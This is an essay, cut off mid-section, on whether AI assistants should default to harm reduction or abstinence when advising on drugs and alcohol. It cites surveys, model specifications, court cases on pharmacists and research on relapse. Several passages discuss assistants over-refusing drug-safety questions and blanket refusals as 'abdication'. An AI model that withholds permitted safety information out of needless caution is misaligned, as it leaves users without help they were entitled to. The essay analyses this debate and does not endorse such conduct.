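# Harm reduction or abstinence: which norm should an AI assistant follow when it gives advice on substance use?

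## The two traditions and why an assistant's default must take a side

Harm reduction is policy or care that lowers the damage from substance use without requiring the person to stop. The abstinence norm is the view that advice and treatment should aim for no use at all. Most help for people who drink, smoke or take drugs follows one approach or a mix of both, and clinicians have argued over them for decades.

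AI assistants such as ChatGPT now answer questions from the same people. An assistant's default is what it does when neither the user nor the deployer (a business or charity that builds a product on an AI company's model) has told it otherwise. Somebody who asks about a drug and explains nothing else gets the default answer, so it matters which of the two norms the default follows.

### Where the two traditions come from

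The modern abstinence tradition mostly descends from Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), which Bill Wilson and Bob Smith founded in 1935. Its 1939 book set out twelve steps, which begin with admitting that one is powerless over alcohol, continue with a moral inventory and amends to the people one has harmed, and end with helping other alcoholics. The first step already contains the case for total abstinence. If a person reliably loses control after one drink, they cannot follow advice to drink moderately and can stay in control only by refusing the first drink.

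Narcotics Anonymous adapted AA's steps for other drugs in 1953. Around the same time, Hazelden, a treatment centre, and a state hospital at Willmar, both in Minnesota, built a residential programme with professional staff around the steps, and many other American centres copied it. AA requires only a desire to stop drinking, so someone who drank that morning can attend a meeting. Treatment programmes were often stricter, and many of them discharged patients who drank or used drugs during their stay.

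Harm reduction has a more scattered history. In 1926 a British government committee under the physician Humphry Rolleston accepted that some patients could not give up morphine or heroin, and that doctors could keep prescribing these drugs to them. In 1965 the New York physicians Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander reported giving 22 heroin users daily methadone, a long-acting opioid that holds off withdrawal. The patients remained dependent on an opioid, but they could work. This was the start of opioid agonist treatment, the long-term treatment of opioid dependence with methadone or buprenorphine.

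Harm reduction grew into a movement because of HIV. Drug users in Amsterdam had begun handing out clean needles in 1984 because they worried about hepatitis B. Two years later, a general practice in Edinburgh reported that about half of the heroin users it had tested had HIV. In 1988, the British government's advisory council on drugs concluded that the virus was a greater threat to public health than drug misuse, which meant that services had to reach people who would keep injecting. That same year, however, the US Congress barred federal funding for needle exchange.

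Harm reduction now also covers drug checking, naloxone (a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose) and, for smokers, the switch from cigarettes to less harmful sources of nicotine. In *People who use drugs are increasingly trying to reduce harm*, Sutherland and Peacock (2025) drew on yearly interviews with hundreds of Australians who use drugs and found that more of them were obtaining naloxone and testing their drugs, although access to testing is still limited. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well chatbots provide this kind of information, describes harm reduction as a public health strategy for improving the health and safety of people who use drugs, and that description doesn't mention stopping.

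### Where they overlap and where they part

The two traditions have moved closer together. Most harm reduction services accept abstinence as a goal for anyone who wants it, and needle exchange staff often help clients find a detoxification bed. Hazelden, probably the best-known twelve-step centre, began offering buprenorphine in 2012, and many abstinence programmes now carry naloxone. Counsellors in both kinds of service want to keep clients alive and would be glad to see them stop using.

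The two traditions still disagree about whether help should depend on stopping. A needle exchange serves a person who doesn't intend to quit, and serves them again the next week. A strict abstinence programme may make a place in treatment or in a recovery house conditional on negative drug tests. It has a serious reason to do so, because one person's drug use puts the other residents at risk while they are trying to stay off drugs too.

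The disagreement about what counts as success is harder to settle, because more data would not obviously help. Suppose someone who used to inject heroin every day now takes methadone and drinks at weekends. A harm reduction worker would call this a good result because the risk of overdose and infection is much lower. Some Narcotics Anonymous groups would not regard the person as clean, since methadone is an opioid. In a milder case, someone who goes from heavy daily drinking to a couple of glasses on Saturday has greatly reduced the damage but is not abstinent.

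A clinic can state its philosophy openly, and people who dislike it can look for another clinic. People who bring questions to an assistant usually haven't chosen it for its approach to drug use. Suppose someone asks for the warning signs of a bad reaction to a drug they intend to take. If the assistant lists the signs, it is practicing harm reduction, even if it first recommends not taking the drug, because its help doesn't depend on the person's stopping. If it offers only that recommendation and the number of a treatment line, it makes its help conditional on abstinence. The assistant has a lot of room to compromise on tone and emphasis, and it can share some facts and withhold others, but it still has to decide whether to share each one.

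### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* puts the January figure at 230 million. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts, but independent polls also find heavy use. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year.

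In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those over 64. Among all adults, 18% use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, which is probably the most relevant of the eight reasons for drug questions.

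In *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults*, Triguero Roura and Mauro (2026) surveyed 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 in April 2026 and found that 32.3% had used generative AI for something related to substances. Of the people who had used it this way, 48% did so at least once a month and about half hardly ever did. In the same group, 93% had asked about risks and other consequences of use, about half had asked about a particular substance, a category that included dosage, and 35% had asked about addiction and related topics.

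The respondents came from a paid online survey panel, and panel members probably use chatbots more than their peers do, so the true share may well be lower. Even after a large downward adjustment, asking about substances is a common use of chatbots among young adults. The reasons are self-reported, and wanting to know the risks is an easy reason to give a researcher. Respondents who had asked about substances also trusted the answers, rating AI slightly more trustworthy on that subject (3.66 on a five-point scale) than in general (3.51).

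The survey left out minors, and the nearest figure for them is on a different subject, mental health. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) found in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

### How an assistant comes to have a default

A model gets its defaults from training. It learns first from an enormous amount of text, which presumably includes both AA literature and needle-exchange leaflets, and then from examples and feedback that teach it which answers its makers prefer. Even if its makers had never thought about drugs, the model would still respond to a drug question in some way, and that response would be its default.

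Several AI companies also publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as "overridable starting points", the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, take priority over these defaults, and neither users nor deployers can switch them off. When instructions conflict, the model should follow a chain of command that ranks OpenAI above the deployer and the deployer above the user.

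OpenAI also separates defaults that can shift on a hint, such as tone, from those that shift only when someone explicitly asks, such as truthfulness. For advice on substance use, this distinction determines whether the assistant changes its answer when a user mentions in passing that they are four months sober, or only when the user explicitly asks for a different approach.

OpenAI argues that intelligence alone is not enough for a model to work out the right norm, because what "helpful and safe" means depends on values, whereas mathematics has objective criteria of success. That seems right for at least half of the dispute between harm reduction and abstinence. Better research could answer the factual question of whether safety information leads people to use more, but whether the man on methadone who drinks at weekends counts as a success depends on what treatment is for.

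A model does not always follow its written default. OpenAI tries to keep its specification zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and it says the two can also differ because training may lag behind a change in the text or teach something nobody intended. Training can never cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned to new cases in unexpected ways. A company could therefore write harm reduction into its specification and still release a model that refuses to answer questions about drugs.

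Deployers can then replace the default with their own. Toxibot, a Spanish-language WhatsApp service from the Argentinian Association of Harm Reduction, lets people question a version of ChatGPT adapted for harm reduction. TalkingDrugs' *Is there a place for AI in harm reduction?* reports that around 30,000 people used it in its first year, with peaks at weekends and around festivals. Glow, an AI coach for people in recovery, comes from the abstinence tradition. In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026), testers asked it whether it would make sense to drink more mindfully instead of stopping. They classed the question as a risk because a bad reply could encourage the behaviour the treatment targets. Glow acknowledged that the question was important, then returned to the user's own account of drinking, in which the bad feelings had come back stronger than before. The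 same question would be a normal starting point in a programme for moderate drinkers.

The assistant is left with the user's own wording, which often reveals little about who is asking. A parent, a nurse and a person in withdrawal could all type the same question. *Who's Asking?* (2025) collected 10,017 questions from a Reddit forum for people recovering from opioid use and used a language model to remove every clue about the asker. Two experts checked a sample of fifty and judged that 94% kept their original intent. So most of these questions make sense without those clues, and an assistant may have nothing else to go on.

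### Refusal as a choice

An assistant can't avoid the dispute by refusing to answer, because the person still has the question. In the survey by Triguero Roura and Mauro, 93% of the young adults who had asked AI about substances had also searched for such information on Google, so most of them know where else to look, and what they find there may be better or much worse. Referral to a professional has limits too. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when "ask your doctor" is less useful advice.

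Refusal has some advantages. An assistant that gives no answer can't give false reassurance, and answers can lead people to skip care. Gallup found that 14% of Americans who had recently used AI for health advice had skipped a visit to a provider because of it, which it projects to about 14 million adults. There seems to be no published study of where people go after a chatbot turns them away, so nobody can yet say which effect is larger. Testers call it over-refusal when an assistant refuses a request it should have answered. For drug questions, what counts as over-refusal depends on the norm one starts from, since an abstinence counsellor may approve of a refusal that a needle-exchange worker would consider over-refusal.

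### Four cases

Suppose an adult plans to take an illegal party drug this weekend and asks what to watch for. The person shows no sign of dependence and has not asked whether to take it. An assistant following the abstinence norm would answer that no use of an unregulated drug is safe and that there is still time to decide against it. An assistant following the harm reduction norm could give the same warning, but would add safety-critical information, meaning facts that can prevent death or serious injury, such as the chance that the drug contains something other than what the seller promised and the symptoms that call for an ambulance. Because the drug is illegal, the request also raises the problem of facilitation, which is help that makes an unlawful or harmful act easier to carry out, as distinct from information about its risks. Listing the signs of an emergency is clearly information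 and naming a seller is clearly facilitation, but much of what this person might ask next falls somewhere in between.

Suppose a person four months sober asks whether two beers at a wedding would be all right. This is legal, and for most adults the risk would be small. The right answer depends on why the person stopped. They may have a substance use disorder, the clinical diagnosis for use that a person cannot control and that causes significant harm, in which case two beers could undo four months of work. Or they may have taken a break from alcohol to lose weight. "Sober" suggests the disorder but doesn't prove it. Under the abstinence norm, the answer is no, ideally with practical help for getting through the evening. Harm reduction doesn't automatically lead to a yes, because relapse is also a harm. But a worker in that tradition would ask about the person's goal and would accept moderate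 drinking as a reasonable one for some people.

A user who says they are 16 asks how to use cannabis more safely. Even where recreational cannabis is legal, shops can't sell it to 16-year-olds, and clinicians in both traditions would prefer the teenager to wait, especially because the adolescent brain is still developing. They disagree about what to tell a teenager who won't wait. OpenAI adds extra safeguards for users under 18, but if teenagers get worse answers when they give their age, they will soon learn to leave it out.

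A person leaving opioid detoxification asks what happens if they use again. The body loses tolerance during detoxification, and opioids slow breathing, so an amount the person used to take routinely may now be enough to stop their breathing. An abstinence counsellor has good reason to explain this because it is about the strongest argument for never using again. A harm reduction worker would explain it too, but would also discuss naloxone, the danger of using alone, and opioid agonist treatment. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone on their first day out would take that additional advice as a precaution or as a sign that everyone expects them to fail.

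## The case for a harm reduction default

Supporters of a harm reduction default start with the person who is going to take the drug anyway. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many people who ask an assistant about a drug have already decided to take it.
2. Accurate warnings make that use less dangerous.
3. Refusing to answer does not stop the use, and it sends people to worse sources.
4. Judgement drives people away from help, including help with stopping.

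If all of this is true, an assistant that gives safety-critical information without asking people to stop using drugs will prevent some deaths and injuries that a refusal would not. People can accept this argument and still think drug use is harmful.

In *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon compare AI assistants to doctors. A US doctor who prescribes heroin commits a crime, but no federal law forbids doctors from advising heroin users on how to lower their risk. Courts have also required doctors to warn patients about dangerous interactions with illegal drugs they already take. Etkin and Joralemon argue that assistants likewise shouldn't help anyone get illegal drugs but shouldn't withhold information that could save a life. They call a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions an "abdication".

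### How well the premises hold up

Many askers have probably already decided to use drugs, but it is hard to say how many. The survey by Triguero Roura and Mauro doesn't settle this, because people also ask about risks in order to decide. A 2026 law review essay, which contains the most detailed defence of the position, treats everyone who looks for harm reduction information as already committed to using. That is surely too strong, since parents and people who are wavering also ask these questions. A warning does the parent no harm, and a calm list of precautions might make the drug seem manageable to someone who is wavering. The essay argues that needle exchange and naloxone programmes have not increased drug use, but that evidence is about those services and applies only indirectly to chatbot answers.

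Warnings probably help most when they call for one simple action, such as phoning an ambulance for someone who won't wake up. They help less when an intoxicated person has to follow several instructions alone. *Screen time*, an article in Drink and Drugs News by the team behind Drugbot, illustrates this, perhaps by accident. Drugbot is a British harm reduction chatbot that the company Substancy developed and the drug treatment charity Cranstoun runs. In the article's hypothetical example, a woman at a concert has taken one drug and asks Drugbot about adding another. Drugbot tells her that the safest option is not to take it, then lists ways to reduce the danger if she does. She follows one piece of the advice and ignores at least two others. She may still be better off than with no answer, but by less than the quality of the answer would suggest.

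The evidence that refusal sends people to worse sources is thin. The law review essay acknowledges the lack of studies and uses it to argue against mandatory refusals, but that lack also weakens its prediction that people will turn to Reddit, TikTok and uninformed friends. More is known about what they would find on Reddit. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) describes how people with opioid use disorder use pseudonymous forums to avoid being marginalised, and how some users there dismiss medication as replacing one drug with another. An assistant's refusal could therefore lead someone to a forum where people talk them out of taking methadone.

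Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher who founded the drug education organisation Know Drugs, told Virdi in *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* that teenagers turn to chatbots because adults often respond to their drug use with fear and shame. This is a good argument for a friendly tone but a weaker one for harm reduction advice, because an assistant could kindly decline a question and offer to help with stopping. To justify a harm reduction default, supporters also have to claim that people experience the refusal itself as a judgement. That seems plausible for someone whom clinics have already turned away, but it needs its own evidence.

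### Duties borrowed from pharmacists

The law review essay also argues that American courts have already imposed harm reduction duties on pharmacists, without using the term, and that the same duties should apply to chatbots. It relies mainly on four cases.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a doctor prescribed a migraine drug without stating a maximum dose, and the pharmacist filled the prescription without comment. The patient took a toxic amount, and a Pennsylvania court upheld a verdict against the pharmacy. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a woman told a pharmacy about her allergies, and it sold her a painkiller that was dangerous for people with them. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knows about a patient's allergies and the danger the drug poses must warn the patient or the doctor, since a phone call takes little effort.

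In Indiana, *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994) requires pharmacists to stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it up unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a Massachusetts pharmacy gave a patient a short list of side effects that left out a significant one. The state's highest court held that the pharmacy was responsible for the omission because it had chosen to give information.

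The essay concludes from these cases that anyone who gives drug information should use what they already know about a person to warn them, refuse only what is clearly dangerous, give complete information once they start answering, and notice when the person's use is escalating.

Calling this harm reduction reads a lot into the rulings. The correct warning in *Happel* was not to take the drug at all, and in *Hooks* the pharmacist's duty was to cut off the supply. An abstinence counsellor could accept both. The rulings overlap with harm reduction in a narrower way that matters for assistants, which is that the customer doesn't have to promise anything to get the warning.

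### Five principles, and where the refusals begin

The essay turns these duties into five principles for AI systems. The first is targeted refusal, which means the assistant declines to help someone increase a dose or to advise on taking a combination known to be dangerous. Second, the information it does give should be accurate, come from pharmacological references and peer-reviewed work, and cover interactions, overdose symptoms and safer practices. Third, it should warn without scolding and include a route to care, such as a poison control line. Fourth, the company should keep only the data it needs for immediate safety. Fifth, the assistant should be open about its limits, including by reminding people that they are talking to an AI and admitting when it is unsure.

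The principles of early warning and minimal data are hard to reconcile. The essay cites *Hooks* to argue that a chatbot should notice escalating use, and its main example is the death of Sam Nelson, a student who had discussed drugs with ChatGPT for eighteen months. The essay says this would not require surveillance across sessions. But eighteen months of conversation spans many sessions, and a system that promptly deletes what users say would miss most of such a pattern. A company would have to choose between the two principles, or let users choose whether the assistant remembers their conversations.

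The essay also distinguishes information from facilitation. Its information category covers the risks of drugs and their interactions, how to recognize and respond to an overdose, safer practices, naloxone, drug checking (including test strips for fentanyl, a very potent opioid) and referral to treatment. Encouraging use counts as facilitation, as does explaining where to buy illegal drugs, how to make them or how to evade the police. The essay also rules out individual "prescriptions" for drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted category under US law, which includes heroin and LSD.

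An assistant that followed a harm reduction default on these terms would refuse many requests. According to the essay, the assistant in the Nelson case should have declined to suggest any amount, explained why the combination was dangerous, and pointed to emergency help. No serious defender of this position wants an assistant that answers everything, though people sometimes describe the choice as one between that and an assistant that answers nothing.

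This line is precise enough for sellers and recipes, but it is less precise about amounts than the essay claims. "Safer practices" could include general information about how much of a drug is dangerous, and an individual prescription clearly goes too far, but many real questions fall between the two. People within harm reduction also draw the line in different places. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded Rebel Harm Reduction, told Virdi that it is a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give dosing advice. Drugbot's makers seem more willing to discuss amounts, since their imagined answer includes advice to take less than planned.

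The Petrie-Flom Center article uses another test, which distinguishes between people who seek safety and people who seek facilitation. This fits the moral difference better, but an assistant can rarely verify a motive, and anyone can add "I want to be safe" to a question. The law review essay's test is harder to get around because it depends mostly on what the answer contains.

### Where the pharmacist comparison breaks down

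American courts have imposed duties to warn less readily than the four cases suggest. In *Morgan v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2000), the Texas Court of Appeals overturned an award of about $1 million to the parents of a teenager who died after taking a prescribed antidepressant. It found that most courts had rejected a general duty on pharmacists to warn about side effects, and it saw no trend towards one. It treated cases like *Riff* as exceptions, in which something specific should have alerted the pharmacist.

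*Happel* and *Cottam* came two years later, but the court in *Happel* described the duty in that case as narrow. *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, an article from the law firm Wilson Elser, describes a later Illinois appeal in which the court distinguished *Happel* because the pharmacy in *Happel* had actually known about the allergies and the danger.

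Even a narrow duty would cover some of the most dangerous conversations. A user who says what they have taken and what they want to add has given the kind of specific fact these courts look for. The rulings offer much less support for answering a general question about a party drug, so the argument for doing that has to rest on ethics and public health.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, courts spared pharmacists liability largely because a doctor who knew the patient had already chosen the drug and was responsible for the warnings. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) points out that this reasoning does not carry over to chatbots, because no doctor stands between a chatbot and the person using it. The paper also says that what would replace it is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed a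 product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed in 2025, but the parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling.

A duty to give complete information could lead AI companies to give none. In *Frye v. Medicare-Glaser* (1992), which the Texas Court of Appeals summarises, a pharmacist put a drowsiness sticker on a bottle but left off the alcohol warning that the computer had suggested. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to hold the pharmacy responsible for the missing warning, because such a rule would discourage pharmacists from using any warning labels. Similarly, if an AI company can lose a lawsuit over a partial answer but not over a refusal, its lawyers could advise it to refuse. To encourage complete answers, the essay would also need a penalty for refusal, which its pharmacist cases don't clearly provide.

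The practical differences between a pharmacist and an assistant matter at least as much as the legal ones. A pharmacist can lose their licence. According to the Petrie-Flom Center article, malpractice standards don't apply to unlicensed software, and such software can't claim the legal immunities that protect needle exchange workers.

A pharmacist also knows what is in the bottle and may notice that the customer is slurring. An assistant has only the user's account of what they took, which is usually based on what a dealer told them. The essay replies that the right comparison is with the help people would otherwise get, not with a doctor. That works for warnings, because "this combination can stop your breathing" is worth hearing even if the user is wrong about exactly what they have. It doesn't work for reassurance, because an assistant that doesn't know what both substances are can't tell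 whether combining them is safe. The argument therefore supports a default of giving warnings freely and reassurance very sparingly, which is narrower than answering drug questions in general.

Finally, a pharmacist controls the supply of the lawful drugs they sell. A pharmacist who refuses a refill keeps the drug from the customer, at least for a while, whereas an assistant that refuses to answer a question only withholds information. *Hooks* is therefore a poor guide to when an assistant should refuse.

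For illegal drugs, the essay cites *Conant v. Walters* (2002), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects doctors who recommend marijuana, as long as they don't prescribe it or help the patient get it. The essay treats chatbots' safety warnings as protected speech too. But elsewhere it uses *Garcia* to argue that chatbot output may not count as speech. If that is right, *Conant* would not protect a chatbot's warnings, and a state might be free to ban them. *Conant* could still be a sensible model for distinguishing advice about a drug from help in getting it.

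### What practitioners and people who use drugs think of AI

Harm reduction workers generally accept the four premises, but many doubt that a general-purpose assistant should act on them without supervision. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs asks where a chatbot gets its information and worries that it pools many sources into advice too general for the person asking. Durjava also worries that a chatbot cannot feel responsible for what happens next. Durjava does not reject the technology but wants some "discreet human vetting" of replies, and wants people who use drugs to take part at every stage, from planning to evaluation.

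Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health tells Filter that such systems are cheap, anonymous and easy to reach, which matters a lot when people are ashamed to ask. Curtis would still want them clinically validated first, and would not let a system give guidance on medical detoxification or recommend medication by itself. Joshua White, who founded the psychedelic peer-support line Fireside Project, tells Virdi that validating people is part of good harm reduction, but that chatbots do it endlessly, while a person has some sense of when to stop.

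Researchers who have consulted practitioners report similarly mixed findings. For *Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice*, Wang, Jacques and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with academics, harm reduction practitioners and one online community moderator. The participants liked the idea of quick, multilingual and less stigmatising answers, but wanted clear limits on what a system may do. Wang (2026) began a doctoral thesis, *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, with a similar workshop and then built a prototype. Expert moderators found it more helpful than the automated tools already on Reddit, though those tools may not be very helpful. The evaluation also found risks that led Wang to call for structured human oversight.

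Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano, who make the harm reduction chatbot Drugbot, argue in *Curated, Not Scraped* that nobody should treat a general-purpose chatbot as a ready-made harm reduction service. They want a system with approved sources, known exclusions and a route to human help. They have an interest in this argument because it describes their own product, and Drugbot differs less from ordinary chatbots than they suggest, since TalkingDrugs lists Wikipedia among its sources. But their approach has a real benefit. When Drugbot wrongly treated swallowing steroids as less harmful than injecting them, the team knew its answers were unreliable and had it refuse all questions on the subject until they had added information and tested it.

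If human vetting is a condition, no general assistant can meet it in full. Drugbot receives about 100 messages a day, and its team tell Drink and Drugs News that they can't read them all. The makers of a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users can't read all of theirs either. They can have experts check samples, test the assistant before release and build in referrals, which is roughly what Drugbot's team do on a small scale. Drugbot's users have opened its service finder 735 times since August, which is few compared with its more than 20,000 messages, although one conversation can contain many messages.

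Vetting also reduces users' privacy, because somebody has to read what they wrote. In *That would be such a game changer*, Frank, Jawa and colleagues interviewed 37 clients of an American harm reduction organisation about a digital tool that would match them to local services. The clients were enthusiastic, especially about live alerts on the drug supply, but worried about surveillance and about where sensitive information might go. TalkingDrugs' *Dealing with Surveillance in Harm Reduction AI Tools* also warns that people whom a monitoring system flags for drug use could lose insurance, treatment or welfare benefits. As a compromise, Drugbot has a panel of experts rate anonymous conversations, but removing the name from a transcript doesn't remove whatever else the user revealed in it.

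## The case for an abstinence default

Harm reduction workers' doubts about unsupervised chatbots are also reasons for an assistant to be cautious, and the most cautious advice about a drug is usually not to take it. Harm reduction writers don't always treat this position fairly. In *‘Incompatible knots’ in harm reduction*, du Plessis complains that they present their own approach as "self-evidently correct" and describe approaches aimed at recovery as punitive and narrow. The complaint seems justified, because people can want an assistant to steer users towards stopping without wanting to punish anyone.

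People often argue about an "abstinence default" without saying which of three policies they mean. Under a refusal policy, the assistant won't discuss drugs except to tell people not to use them and where to find treatment. Under a recommendation policy, it answers the question, warnings included, but recommends that the person not use. Under a support-on-request policy, it supports abstinence only for people who have already chosen it.

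An assistant can recommend abstinence under either norm. The policy is consistent with harm reduction because its warnings come without conditions, and harm reduction can encourage people to stop, as Kleinig argued in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction* (2008). It also meets the abstinence norm because its advice aims at no use. The two sides could still disagree about how prominent the recommendation should be, but they disagree most sharply about refusal.

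### People who cannot moderate

Alcoholics Anonymous has never held that everybody who drinks must stop. Its 1939 book describes heavy drinkers who can cut down when they have a good enough reason, such as a doctor's warning, and distinguishes them from alcoholics, who can't. It leaves readers to work out which they are.

An assistant is less able to judge whether someone can drink in moderation than an AA sponsor, who may have known them for years. People who can and people who can't could both ask whether two beers at a wedding would be all right. Suppose one asker in ten can't moderate and would relapse after the two beers, and suppose everyone follows the advice they get. Advising everyone to abstain would then prevent one relapse for every nine people it needlessly deprived of a small pleasure. Abstinence is therefore the better advice as long as a relapse is more than nine times as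 bad as missing two beers, which it surely is.

This argument is good when the question suggests a past problem, as the word "sober" does, but it gets weaker when a smaller share of the people asking are vulnerable. An assistant that recommended abstinence to every adult who asked which wine goes with fish would annoy nearly all of them, and people might then ignore it when the advice mattered. Clinicians in abstinence programmes may object that they have watched many patients try to moderate and fail, but they see a skewed sample, because people who cut down successfully have little reason to enter a residential programme. Researchers still dispute how many people with an alcohol problem can learn to drink moderately.

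The calculation also assumes that people do what the assistant recommends, and people with severe addictions are the least able to. Philosophers disagree about how much control they have. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) describes one camp that thinks addiction is so compulsive that a person addicted to heroin can't validly consent to a heroin prescription, and another that thinks craving is an ordinary appetite people can resist when they have reason to. Krieger takes a middle position, that addiction damages people's ability to choose whether to use a drug but leaves them able to choose sensibly between different sources or forms of it.

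If that is right, someone who can't reliably refuse a drug may still be able to act on a warning about contaminated supplies or using alone. An assistant that withheld such warnings would leave this person with only the advice they are least able to follow. The fact that some people can't moderate their use is therefore a reason to recommend abstinence, especially to anyone who shows signs of a disorder, but not to withhold warnings.

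### Clear goals and the abstinence violation effect

The most practical argument for abstinence is probably that it leaves a person nothing to decide at the bar. Someone with a two-drink limit has to apply it after two drinks, when their judgement is worse, and can always find a reason to make tonight an exception. Many people who have never attended a twelve-step meeting would recognise this problem from trying to give up cigarettes or biscuits.

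The usual objection to a strict goal is that missing it does more damage. The psychologist Alan Marlatt, who became a prominent advocate of harm reduction, called this the abstinence violation effect. *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of Marlatt's model, distinguishes a lapse, the first breach of the goal, from a relapse, a return to uncontrolled drinking or the abandonment of the goal. According to the model, whether a lapse becomes a relapse depends partly on how the person explains it. Someone who thinks "I have no willpower and never will" feels guilty, and may drink more to escape the guilt or conclude that there is no point in trying. Blaming the lapse on something fixable, such as not having a plan for a party, lets the person make a plan for the next one.

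Forsyth (1991) found partial support for the effect in *Attributions, Affect and Self-Efficacy*, which compared 51 people who had recently quit smoking and stayed off, 46 who had slipped and then stopped again, and 52 who had relapsed. A weakness of this kind of comparison is that people who have relapsed may explain the first cigarette in light of what followed.

Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations* by having smokers record their reactions on palmtop computers within minutes. The 105 people who lapsed felt guilty and discouraged, and they lost confidence in their ability to quit. But the strength of the reaction was unrelated to how much they had smoked or how long they had abstained. Their explanations for the lapse mattered much less than Marlatt's theory predicts. The main exception was that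 people who blamed something they could have controlled felt worse and guiltier.

Dieters react similarly. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* describes two studies in which people felt more guilt, worry and failure when they broke their diets, but not when they were only tempted. The evidence that lapses make people feel terrible is decent, but the evidence for the model's explanation of why is much weaker. These findings give the least support to the step that matters most for an assistant, from feeling terrible to using more heavily. None of the studies compares a strict goal with a flexible one, and a person who has three drinks against a limit of two has also broken a rule.

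In Marlatt's model, the most dangerous way to explain a lapse is as a permanent personal failing beyond one's control, and AA's first step, admitting that one is powerless over alcohol, sounds a lot like that. AA members could answer that the step concerns what happens after the first drink, and that their groups welcome back people who have lapsed. An assistant can take the same approach by keeping abstinence as the goal and treating a lapse as one bad evening that the person can learn from.

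A clear goal helps only people who have adopted it, and someone who has never thought of stopping doesn't adopt one just because a chatbot recommends it. The advantages of a clear goal are therefore mainly an argument for the third policy, support on request. If someone has told an assistant they are staying off alcohol, it shouldn't offer them a moderate drinking plan because of a single lapse.

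### Warnings that sound like permission

While campaigning for president in 2000, George W. Bush said that needle exchange programmes signalled "nothing but abdication" and that children deserved "a clear, unmixed message". Kleinig quotes the statement and takes it more seriously than many supporters of harm reduction would. Giving someone a list of precautions can sound like consent, because it presupposes that they will use the drug.

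The Catholic bioethicist Anthony Fisher raised a subtler version of this worry in 1999, when Australians were debating supervised injecting rooms. Murray (2024) reports in *A Theological Justification for the Provision of Medically Supervised Injecting Facilities* that Fisher thought people who inject drugs would take such rooms to mean "we don't really expect you to give up drugs". On this view, low expectations harm the people who most need somebody to believe they can stop. A person just out of detoxification could easily take the same message from an AI assistant's paragraph on naloxone.

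Murray, a nurse who has worked in harm reduction clinics, replies that the services are meant to tell people that others value their lives even when they themselves don't, and that patients have to survive to complete rehabilitation. That is true, but Fisher was writing about what people hear, which may differ from what the staff mean. People who walk past an injecting room draw their own conclusions, but an assistant has the advantage that it can explain in the same reply that it hopes the person stays off the drug and that the warning is there in case they don't. Some readers will still skip the part about staying off the drug.

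Another reply is that harm reduction is morally neutral about drug use and so doesn't imply approval of it. Keane's *Critiques of harm reduction, morality and the promise of human rights* defends this professed neutrality as a powerful move in a debate already full of moral judgement. Hathaway would prefer advocates of harm reduction to state their values openly, and proposes liberal ones such as tolerance and respect for civil liberties.

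Kleinig thinks neutrality is impossible, because people have to use values to decide what counts as a harm and how much it matters. Kleinig also points out that most defenders of harm reduction would be troubled if a programme greatly increased drug use, even if it reduced the damage overall, so they evidently care about the use itself. Kleinig's position seems better for an assistant. A user who asks "so you think it's fine?" deserves a straighter answer than a statement of neutrality. The assistant could say that it would rather the person didn't take the drug, and that it doesn't want them to get hurt if they do.

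Opponents of harm reduction apply the permission argument selectively. Kleinig notes that critics once said seat belts would encourage reckless driving, yet conservatives who oppose needle exchange rarely object to seat belts. There is also some evidence against the related fear that forgiving a lapse encourages the next one. *Rethinking success in public health education and promotion* cites studies, mostly outside drug use, in which people who didn't condemn themselves for a lapse were more likely to get back on track. The paper uses these studies to support its own framework. The studies also concern people who were already trying to change, so they provide little evidence about teenagers who haven't started using.

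Experiments have not settled whether safety information increases substance use, but a list of precautions alone may sound permissive. That risk is a reason for an assistant to recommend abstinence rather than only list precautions. The reason is stronger for a 16-year-old or someone newly abstinent than for someone who injects every day and is unlikely to take a warning as encouragement. Supporters of refusing to give safety information would have to show that warnings increase use enough for the added harm to outweigh the injuries they prevent.

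### Complicity

Some people would object to helping with drug use even if the help had no effect on how much anyone used. They think a person who assists with a harmful or unlawful act shares the blame for it. Krieger takes this objection seriously despite defending "safer supply", in which doctors prescribe patients the drug they are addicted to. That practice is much more controversial than giving advice.

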